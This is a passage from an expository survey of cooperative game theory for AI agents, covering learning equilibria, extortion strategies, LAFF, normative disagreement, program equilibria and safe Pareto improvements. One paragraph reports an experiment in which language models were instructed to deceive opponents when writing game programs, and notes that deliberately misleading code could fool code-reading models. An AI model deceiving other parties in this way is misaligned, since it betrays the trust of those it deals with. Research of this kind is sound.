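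Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, built such an equilibrium. Each agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs, and a punishing policy for each other player, which holds that player's payoff as low as possible. It also learns how much a player could gain by defecting while the rest cooperate. Write C for a player's average payoff from cooperating, D for the payoff from defecting against cooperators, and R for the most the player can get under punishment. The others then punish a defection for

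K = (D − C)/(C − R) rounds, rounded up.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, this is (1/4)/(1/2), which rounds up to one round. A player who always defects alternates between 1 and, under punishment, 1/4, for an average of 0.625. Cooperating would have brought 0.75, so defecting lowers the player's average. When K needs no rounding, a defector averages exactly as much as a cooperator. Jacq and colleagues found that, in practice, an extra round of punishment made the method more robust.

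Foolproof Cooperative Learning is provably a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which no player has a built-in advantage. The proof also assumes that everyone sees everyone else's actions and payoffs, that the agents agree in advance on when each will experiment, and that only one player deviates at a time. In experiments, two standard selfish learners never scored higher against the algorithm than it scored against itself. In a three-player game about dividing a cake, one of the selfish learners learned to share and received a third of the cake, like everyone else.

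A partner who is still learning makes odd moves that can look like defection, a problem that the shared schedule of experiments avoids. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) addresses this problem with a learned tit-for-tat agent. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' payoffs and a punishing policy on the negative of the partner's payoff. It then fits two models to the partner's moves, one that assumes the partner is also learning to cooperate by a similar method and one that allows any behavior. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent treats this as defection and punishes the partner for the next 20 rounds.

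Two learned tit-for-tat agents converged to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a small grid game about collecting coins. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that ran the same statistical test on its own moves and defected only when it expected to pass. It also ended up cooperating, but it could profit for a while first. Clifton and Riché then let two designers choose their agents and the test's sensitivity for a 4,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. In equilibrium, the designer who had to use learned tit-for-tat got −1.23 a round, and the one who was free to choose an exploiter got −1.08.

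Both methods require the agents to share a standard of cooperation, because each agent punishes departures from that standard. Suppose two firms' agents can choose a project that pays them 10 and 1 or a project that pays 5 each. An agent that maximizes the sum expects the first project, while one that maximizes the smaller payoff expects the second. Each would mistake the other's honest attempt to cooperate for defection and punish it. This problem largely disappears in symmetric games, because the players can take turns in the roles that maximize the sum and so receive equal shares. For other games, Clifton and Riché say that the people deploying the agents should ideally agree on a measure of joint welfare beforehand. They also assume that the agents know each other's payoffs. If the agents had to ask for this information, each side would have a reason to misstate its payoffs.

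Punishment can also leave the punisher below its payoff floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agent facing a constant defector gets 0 when it cooperates and 1/4 when it punishes, so it averages 1/8, half its maximin value. A designer could fix this by making the punishment last until the other player cooperates again, since mutual defection gives the agent exactly its maximin value.

Powers and colleagues pointed out that no repair is possible in Chicken. An algorithm with a floor must nearly always swerve against a driver who never does, because crashing yields less than the maximin value of 0.5. Anyone facing such an algorithm can therefore get about 1.5 a round by always going straight. Two such algorithms can form a learning equilibrium only if each already gets about 1.5, but their payoffs never add up to more than 2. So a designer has to choose between guaranteeing the floor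 against every opponent and making cooperation an equilibrium in every game.

Punishing also requires information about the other players. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied algorithms that use only a player's own past actions and payoffs. Some of these reach the highest total payoff in a broad class of games if everyone uses them. They proved that for every algorithm that does this, there is a game in that class where some player gains by switching to another algorithm. With one well-known algorithm, a player only has to set one parameter to twice the others' value to lead the group to outcomes chosen as if that player's payoff counted double. The agents in Foolproof Cooperative Learning avoid this result because they see each other's actions and payoffs and can coordinate their response.

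### Partners that no algorithm can learn to work with

The methods so far work with copies of themselves or with a limited class of opponents. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every willing partner, even if those partners always forgive mistakes.

They call the learner Alice and the partner Bob. In each round both choose one of N actions, with N at least 3, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Alice knows these payoffs but not Bob's policy. Bob is "open-ended", which means that if Alice settles on any one action for good, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action and not on anything she did before. The theorem says that for every learning algorithm Alice could use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her average payoff falls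 short of the best fixed action's by at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows.

The proof first considers the case where Alice eventually settles on one action. Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly settled, and from then on match her only if she plays the action she was least likely to choose. She will probably never find out that this action would have given her a payoff of 1 every round. If she never stops experimenting, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with an action and play at random for longer than that before he starts to match her. Any action would have given her a payoff of 1 in the long run if she had stuck to it, but she always switches too early. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments for algorithms that might do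 either.

Alice can still guarantee her floor of 1/N in this game by choosing at random, and if Bob plays at random, she gets 1/N whatever she does. The theorem rules out a guarantee that she will also get the gains from cooperation with every partner who would eventually offer them.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which Bob's policy is tailored to Alice's algorithm without regard to his own payoffs. He may therefore have no reason to follow it. If Alice's algorithm sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't, his policy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

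Alice can also succeed if there is a fixed limit on how long she must try an action to learn its value. Such a limit exists for partners who remember only the last few rounds, so the theorem does not contradict the results of Powers and colleagues. But there is no such limit for some ordinary learning methods, such as fictitious play, which responds to the average of everything the other player has done. If Alice has played one action for 1,000 rounds, she may need to play another for more than 1,000 rounds before a partner using fictitious play follows her.

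Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, pursued the idea of limited memory. They measure a player's regret against what it could have earned with different moves, taking into account how opponents would have reacted. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players in their Prisoner's Dilemma have little regret and earn 0.6 each per round, whereas learners who minimize ordinary regret end up with 0.2. Without limits on memory, the new regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game, as Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem would suggest. With such limits and some further conditions, Liu and colleagues give algorithms whose regret per round shrinks to zero, and in their experiments these algorithms reached more cooperative outcomes in the Stag Hunt. Such a learner also keeps its payoff floor in the long run, because its regret is measured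 against alternatives that include always playing the maximin policy, but this holds only against opponents who satisfy the conditions.

Another approach is to assume that partners behave sensibly. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers a population of no-regret learners who do well with one another. A newcomer may still fail to cooperate with them at first, because the members may recognize each other by an arbitrary opening sequence of moves and take anyone who gets it wrong for an impostor.

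The newcomer can learn the handshake from records of past games. Loftin and colleagues' agent imitates a member for the opening rounds and then commits to a fixed policy, chosen so that a partner who responds well to it gets about as much as they would from a fellow member. The agent needs far fewer records to imitate the opening than it would to imitate the whole game, because with two actions per player there are 1,024 possible histories of five rounds but about 10^60 of 100 rounds. Loftin and colleagues guarantee only the partner's payoff. They expect that outcomes that are good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but they do not prove a floor for the agent.

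## Does a payoff floor prevent exploitation?

A payoff floor limits how much a player can lose, but not how much of the gain from cooperation an opponent can take. Roman and colleagues concede this in their conclusion. ARCTIC protects its user against adversaries, who set out to do harm, but not against opponents who only want to maximize their own payoff. These opponents can push ARCTIC into accepting less than a fair share, as long as it gets more than its maximin value.

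### Extortion above the floor

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how far this can go. In their extortion strategies, one player picks a factor χ greater than 1 and plays so that, in the long run,

extortioner's average − P = χ × (partner's average − P),

whatever the partner does. Here P is the payoff from mutual defection, which is 1/4 with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far. Press and Dyson's formulas give the following policy for an extortion factor of 3.

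| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 30% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Press and Dyson proved the relation with determinants, but there is a simpler way to see why it holds. Count the extortioner's move in the round just played as 100% if it was cooperation and 0% if it was defection. The table then changes the extortioner's probability of cooperating by

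0.2 × (extortioner's gain over 1/4 − 3 × partner's gain over 1/4).

After mutual cooperation, for example, both players have gained 1/2, so the change is 0.2 × (1/2 − 3/2), or −20 percentage points. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so the extortioner's average gain must be three times the partner's. This holds even if the partner remembers more of the past.

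The partner can only choose a point on the line:

| Partner's policy | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Always cooperate | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Since the two scores rise together, the partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The partner then gets 0.45, which is above the floor of 0.25 but below the 0.75 that mutual cooperation would bring, while the extortioner gets more than 0.75. A player who keeps ARCTIC's running account would record an average gain of 0.2 a round above the floor and conclude that it could safely keep cooperating.

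With an extortion factor of 10, the extortioner's best score rises only to 0.90 while the partner's falls to 0.31, so the partner would lose little by defecting. With a factor of 1, the same formulas can produce tit-for-tat.

Whether the partner should give in depends on whether the extortioner might change policy. Against a fixed policy, refusing only costs the partner money. Press and Dyson simulated a partner who improved its own score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and in every run the partner ended up playing the way that gave the extortioner its best score. But if the extortioner is watching and can adapt, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. With a factor of 3, switching to constant defection lowers the partner's payoff by 0.2 a round and the extortioner's by 0.6.

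People often refuse to cooperate fully with an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous co-players, because people held back their cooperation. The result can reverse when refusal is pointless. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the games were long enough for people to learn, and extortion earned more than generosity when people knew they faced a computer. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, let people try extortion themselves. People succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games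 their attempts destroyed cooperation.

### Making exploitation unprofitable

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, require more than a payoff floor. They call an algorithm non-exploitable if an opponent has no incentive to use a policy that holds the algorithm below some fair value, so the definition depends on the opponent's payoff as well as the algorithm's.

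Their standard of fairness is the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each player 3/4. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, it gives each driver 1, for instance if a coin flip decides each round who goes straight.

The formal definition covers opponents who follow a fixed rule based on the last few rounds. Such an opponent counts as an exploiter if the player's best reply earns clearly less than the fair value and the opponent gets more than its own fair share when the player uses the maximin policy. A non-exploitable algorithm keeps every exploiter's long-run average payoff from exceeding that fair share.

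A driver in Chicken who always goes straight meets both conditions, since the best reply earns 0.5 and the maximin policy gives the driver 1.5. The Press and Dyson extortioner does not meet the second condition, because the maximin policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to always defect, which leaves any opponent with at most 1/4. So the definition, read literally, does not cover extortion in the game that made it famous, although DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm does resist it.

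The algorithm is LAFF, short for Lead and Follow Fairly. It knows both players' payoffs and switches between four methods:

- The Conditional Follower learns a best reply by trial and error. If its average falls short of the fair value by more than learning can explain, it treats this as exploitation and plays as the Egalitarian Leader instead.
- The Bully Leader insists on the outcome that is best for LAFF among those it can enforce by punishment.
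- The Egalitarian Leader plays its part in the egalitarian solution and punishes departures from it.
- The Conditional Maximin method plays the maximin policy unless the opponent is getting more than its fair share, in which case it also switches to the Egalitarian Leader.

LAFF starts with the methods that could earn the most and moves to the next one when its average payoff falls below the current target. It returns to the Conditional Follower between the other methods, because an opponent with a fixed rule might allow any level of payoff.

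As in Foolproof Cooperative Learning, the punishment phase lasts just long enough to make cheating a losing choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round is again enough, so the Egalitarian Leader plays tit-for-tat.

DiGiovanni and Tewari proved guarantees for LAFF against three classes of opponent. Regret here means the total amount by which LAFF falls short of the benchmark in the last column.

| Opponent | How it behaves | LAFF's benchmark |
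|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds | The best average any policy could earn, provided this is at least the fair value |
| Follower | Learns a best reply once LAFF settles down | The egalitarian share if the follower insists on its own, or the Bully Leader's target if the follower accepts anything |
| Adversarial | Does anything at all | The maximin value, provided the opponent gets clearly less than its fair share from maximin play |

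With high probability, regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls roughly as 1/T^(1/3), so a game must last a thousand times longer to cut that bound to a tenth.

### What refusal costs

The provisos in the table leave out the opponents that LAFF punishes. Suppose LAFF meets the extortioner with a factor of 3. It detects that it can't reach 0.75 and plays tit-for-tat. Neither side cooperates after both defect, so they soon settle into mutual defection, with 0.25 each per round. The extortioner gets 0.6 less per round than it would against a compliant partner, and LAFF gets 0.2 less than it would by complying.

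In Chicken, a player can't both guarantee the floor and deter bullies, and LAFF can end up below the floor. If it keeps following the coin against a driver who always goes straight, they crash half the time. The bully averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would have averaged by taking turns, but LAFF averages 0.25, half of what it could have guaranteed by swerving. DiGiovanni and Tewari accept this loss to deter bullying.

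The hope is that exploiters will stay away, which requires that whoever designs the opponent knows what LAFF will do. DiGiovanni and Tewari tested this with a tournament among eight algorithms in eleven games, each lasting 200,000 rounds. One entrant, Bully, commits to the enforceable outcome that is best for itself. These are its average payoffs as the first player:

| Bully's opponent | Bully's average | Opponent's average |
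|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, an ordinary learner | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| M-Qubed | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Another Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

M-Qubed's cap on losses did little to discourage the use of Bully. LAFF discouraged it much more, but earned less against Bully than either of the more compliant learners did. A designer who expects to face LAFF does best by also choosing LAFF, which earns 0.77 as first player, compared with 0.61 for Bully. Two copies of LAFF are therefore in a learning equilibrium within this pool of algorithms.

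But Bully and Q-learning are too, and if two designers both pick Bully, hoping to face an opponent that gives in, they do worst of all. LAFF resists exploitation but can still exploit others. In its games as first player against Q-learning, it received 0.90 and Q-learning received 0.66.

The experimental results did not fully match the theorem. In three of the eleven games, LAFF's regret kept growing against opponents it should have handled. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that its tests were hard to tune or that the games were too short. They also think LAFF punishes too readily, because it does so whenever its own payoff is unfairly low, even if the opponent is also doing badly and has no reason to keep playing the same way.

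### When sincere players disagree about fairness

Like Clifton and Riché's punishing agents, LAFF needs a standard of fairness, and an opponent may honestly hold a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a game where two players get nothing unless they make the same choice. One choice gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Maximizing the sum of their payoffs favors the first choice, maximizing the smaller payoff favors the second, and maximizing the product of their expected payoffs favors a fair coin toss between the two. All three standards are impartial in the sense that swapping the players' names would not change which outcome each standard favors.

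Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents cooperated well with unfamiliar partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game with one obvious form of cooperation. In the unequal games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that had the same standard, and much worse with those that had a different one.

The clearest numbers come from an unequal coin game, in which collecting coins together produces the highest total but benefits one player more. One agent maximized the total, while the other cared about both the total and inequality. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of these standards, and 0 means cooperation failed. The pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped positions, presumably because each agent's standard then favored the other player. Agents in this game sometimes classified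 a partner's attempt at fairness as defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues made some agents flexible by giving them a set of acceptable standards and having them check, before punishing a partner, whether it was merely following another standard in the set. Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up playing by the rigid agent's standard, so agents can gain by being rigid.

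Rigidity also hurts both players when neither gives way. In the matching game, suppose the first player holds out for 4 and the second for 2, and that each standard is an equilibrium when both follow it. The first player then can't get more than 2. Otherwise, holding out would beat going along with the second player's standard, and that standard wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player can't get more than 1. Both may get much less if they punish each other.

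Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player accepts a bargain they consider unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the split the player considers fair. In his example, four rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 12 points, and four rounds of mutual defection give each 8. A player who considers 12 each fair should refuse 11 if the other side gets 13, since accepting would reward people for inflating their claims. The player can accept 10 if the other side gets 11, because the other side would have had 12 by agreeing to the fair split.

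*Cooperative Oracles* turns this rule into a formal procedure and applies it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player. Each player thinks that they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every point that a player falls short of 1.1, they lower the most they will let the other get by 0.1, starting from 0.8. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77. They lose about a quarter of the gains from cooperation, and neither benefits from claiming too much.

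The guarantees in this section can be ranked by how much they require of the other player. The maximin floor requires nothing, so it holds against everyone. Deterrence is more ambitious, but it works only on opponents who can foresee the punishment and prefer to avoid it, and in games like Chicken a player may have to give up the floor to make the threat credible. A fair share is the most valuable of the three, but no player can guarantee it alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no policy can get more than 1/4 against someone who always defects, so a player can get 3/4 only if the other is willing to cooperate on terms that both accept.

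## Can players who see each other's programs cooperate without risk?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does gets both safety and cooperation. But if both players make promises like this at the same time, the promises may not determine what happens. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) considers two players who each promise to match the other's action. They keep their promises if both cooperate, but also if both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

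Program games avoid this circularity. Each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's text before choosing an action. A promise then depends on a text that already exists rather than on an action not yet chosen. R. Preston McAfee described such games in 1984, and J. V. Howard in 1988. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the central concept. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

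In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 49), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. Laws and constitutions also make governments partly readable to one another.

### The matching program

The early papers on program games all arrived at the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. With the payoffs used so far, its matches go as follows:

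- Against an exact copy, both programs find that the texts match. Both cooperate and get 3/4.
- Against a program that always defects, the texts differ. Both defect and get 1/4.
- Against a program that always cooperates, the texts differ again. The matching program defects and gets 1, while the cooperator gets 0.

The matching program cooperates only with a copy of itself, and a copy always cooperates back. It therefore gets at least 1/4, its maximin value, against every program. No ordinary policy can combine this guarantee with cooperation in a single round. The same approach works in the Stag Hunt, where two copies get 1 each and the guaranteed minimum is again 1/4.

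Two matching programs are also in equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and so gets at most 1/4 instead of 3/4. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium.

The matching program is fragile because it compares texts and ignores what they do. Two matching programs will defect against each other if only one of them contains an extra space or, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a comment in the code. Both players then keep their floor but lose the gains from cooperation. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance which programs belong on it.

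### Proving that the other player will cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that reason about what the other program will do. Their FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cannot find a proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so it defects and gets 1/4. It can easily prove that a program that always cooperates will do so, and then both players cooperate and get 3/4.

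When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent endless regress. According to the theorem, whenever the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a statement P, they can also prove P itself. This is surprising because a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

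Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first finds it and cooperates.
2. There is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, so the second cooperates too. P is therefore true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the programs' definitions, so the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
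4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

This argument works even if the programs have different text or are written in different programming languages. FairBot also guarantees its player at least the maximin payoff, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed that FairBots still cooperate with each other if they check only proofs up to a fixed length, as long as that limit is high enough. The limit doesn't lower a FairBot's guaranteed minimum payoff, because a FairBot that reaches the limit without finding a proof defects. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory of these limited programs so that a computer can check it.

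FairBot cooperates even with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 3/4 where it could have had 1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails the second test, but cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, which pass both. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and without the extra axiom PrudentBot cannot prove that no such proof exists.

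It is not obvious that a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld describes an opponent who chooses with equal probability between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A player who defects against the unconditional cooperator gains 1/4 when facing it but loses at least 1/2 when facing the other program.

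The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output.

### Running the other program

A program that can't analyze its opponent can still simulate it and copy what it does, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation, which ends the loop. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

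If two copies play each other with ε set to 1%, the first has a 1% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the second copy, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first. After 99 simulations on average, the chain ends with a program that cooperates without running another simulation. Every program above that one in the chain copies its action, so both players are certain to cooperate.

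Against an unconditional defector, the simulating program cooperates 1% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.2475, 0.0025 below the floor. In general the loss is ε/4, and no opponent can cause a larger one, because any program that cooperates more often also raises the simulating program's payoff. The simulating program cooperates fully with a willing partner, while an ordinary policy with the same maximum loss in a single round can cooperate only 1% of the time.

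A lower ε brings the guarantee closer to the floor but takes more computing time. At ε = 0.1%, the greatest loss is 0.00025 and two copies need 999 simulations on average. A high ε makes defection attractive. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the upper limit for equilibrium as ε = 2/3, where an unconditional defector earns as much as a cooperator.

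The table shows each program's average payoff.

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| FairBot | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| PrudentBot | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Simulation, ε = 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2475 | 0.75 |

Oesterheld also proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, so designers don't have to agree beforehand on which of the three to use. The simulating program sometimes cooperates with defectors, so PrudentBot has to be changed slightly to accept an opponent that defects against defectors with high probability. The matching program doesn't cooperate with any of the three.

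### When a language model does the reading

These guarantees assume that each program sees the other's full text and draws only correct conclusions from it. Neither has been easy in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Newer models probably do better, but any errors weaken the guarantee of a minimum payoff. A player who mistakes one defector in ten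 for a cooperator loses 0.025 a game on average against defectors. An opponent could raise the error rate by writing deliberately misleading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's last version. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Code-reading probably did not protect the honest agents, because the programs inspected each other's code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterward, when they relied on what had happened so far.

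Glass had players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. A language model then decided whether each strategy, after reading another, would share a sum of money or keep it all. Of the nine strategies, seven set conditions for sharing, and all seven refused to share with the strategy that always kept everything, which finished last. One of the top strategies shared with others if and only if they would share with it. Kalai and colleagues warn about this kind of circular promise, but when the strategy met itself, the model decided that it would share. According to Glass, a language model is not confused by rewording, but it sometimes misjudges a cooperative strategy and decides against sharing with it.

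Agents may also see only part of each other's code, or only know that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. But with partial information, a program that cooperates can no longer be sure of its payoff floor, because a defector may look the same as a cooperator.

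Players can avoid reading each other's code by delegating to a common mediator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then gives each player the same guarantee as the matching program, without the need to write matching text. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games of this kind. The models always defected when they played a game once without any such arrangement. Mediators, and contracts that specify payments between the players, restored the most cooperation, ahead of repeated play and reputation.

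### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

The matching program extends to other games. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach an outcome in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible, meaning that some combination of policies produces it, and gives each player at least their individually rational payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to if that player responds as well as possible. With two players, it equals the maximin value.

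The proof relies on punishment. Each player submits a program that plays its part in the target outcome if the other program makes the same proposal, and otherwise plays the policy that holds the other player's payoff as low as possible. A player who submits anything else gets at most their individually rational payoff. The target outcome gives them at least that much, so they have no reason to deviate. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than their maximin value, because they could submit a program that always plays the maximin policy.

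Tennenholtz's players choose their actions independently, which excludes some good outcomes. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two parents each either insist on custody of a child or yield. If exactly one insists, that parent gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. If the parents randomize independently, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 1.25 each. If they let one coin toss decide who insists, each can expect 2.5.

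The parents can toss this coin without a third party. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, with a contract under which the first parent insists if the numbers match and the second insists if they differ. If either parent picks at random, the result is fair whatever the other does. Kalai and colleagues build a general version of this lottery into the players' commitments and prove that two players can then reach every individually rational division, including those that require a shared coin. Either player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

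Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that simulate each other can reach nearly all of these outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not if each has only its own. In games with three or more players, a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, may never finish. It may also be unable to determine whether a player who defects is cheating or punishing someone else. Shared random numbers let the programs agree on how many steps to simulate, and so work out who defected first.

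So in many equilibria, a player can be exploited and still get more than the floor. In Oesterheld's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 0.45 and the second gets 0.85. Press and Dyson's extortioner with a factor of 3 gets the same division from a partner who gives in. In a program game, the players can submit programs that produce this division in equilibrium, because a player who refuses it gets only 0.25.

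### Why Chicken is still a problem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both punishes the other player and protects the player who does it. In Chicken, going straight punishes the other driver but doesn't protect the driver who does it. Suppose both drivers submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and goes straight otherwise. Two copies swerve and get 1 each, and a driver who submits anything else gets at most 0.5. This is an equilibrium, but it isn't safe. If the other driver submits a program that always goes straight, or the same program with an extra space, both crash and get 0.

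If a designer makes the program safe by having it swerve whenever the texts differ, the other driver can submit a program that always goes straight and get a payoff of 1.5. Powers and colleagues found the same conflict for learning algorithms, and being able to read the opponent's program does not remove it. By the same argument, no two exactly safe programs can be in equilibrium in Chicken.

The drivers must also choose among the equilibria. Programs can sustain a division of 1.5 and 0.5 in favor of either driver, 1 each, and many divisions in between. If each driver submits a program that accepts only 1.5 for its owner, both go straight and crash, even though the crash is predictable from the programs' code. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect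 that talking beforehand will usually get both parties to the same contract. But talking doesn't remove the conflict over which contract to sign, and a driver who can commit before the talks has a reason to do so.

Whether proof-based programs cooperate can also depend on which outcome they look for first. Oesterheld points out that FairBots cooperate with each other because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. If each instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when it found one, the same logic would lead both to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers can easily see which outcome their programs should look for first, but in Chicken the designers would choose different ones. They could still agree on what their programs should do if their demands conflict, and some safe Pareto improvements are program equilibria that implement such an agreement.

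## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and how is one proved?

Players who can't agree on who should give way may still agree on what should happen if neither does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; longer journal version, 2022) develops a formal theory of such agreements. In the paper's setting, each player delegates the game to a representative, such as an employee, a committee or a program. The player trusts the representative to play well but can't predict what it will do. By default, each player tells their representative to play the game as it stands. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a different set of instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as under this default, however the default would have turned out.

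### The Demand Game

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, find oil in the desert between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. The payoffs below come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's draft of December 2021, with Aliceland choosing the row. (The conference version puts war at −5 each, which makes no difference to the argument.)

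| Demand Game | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

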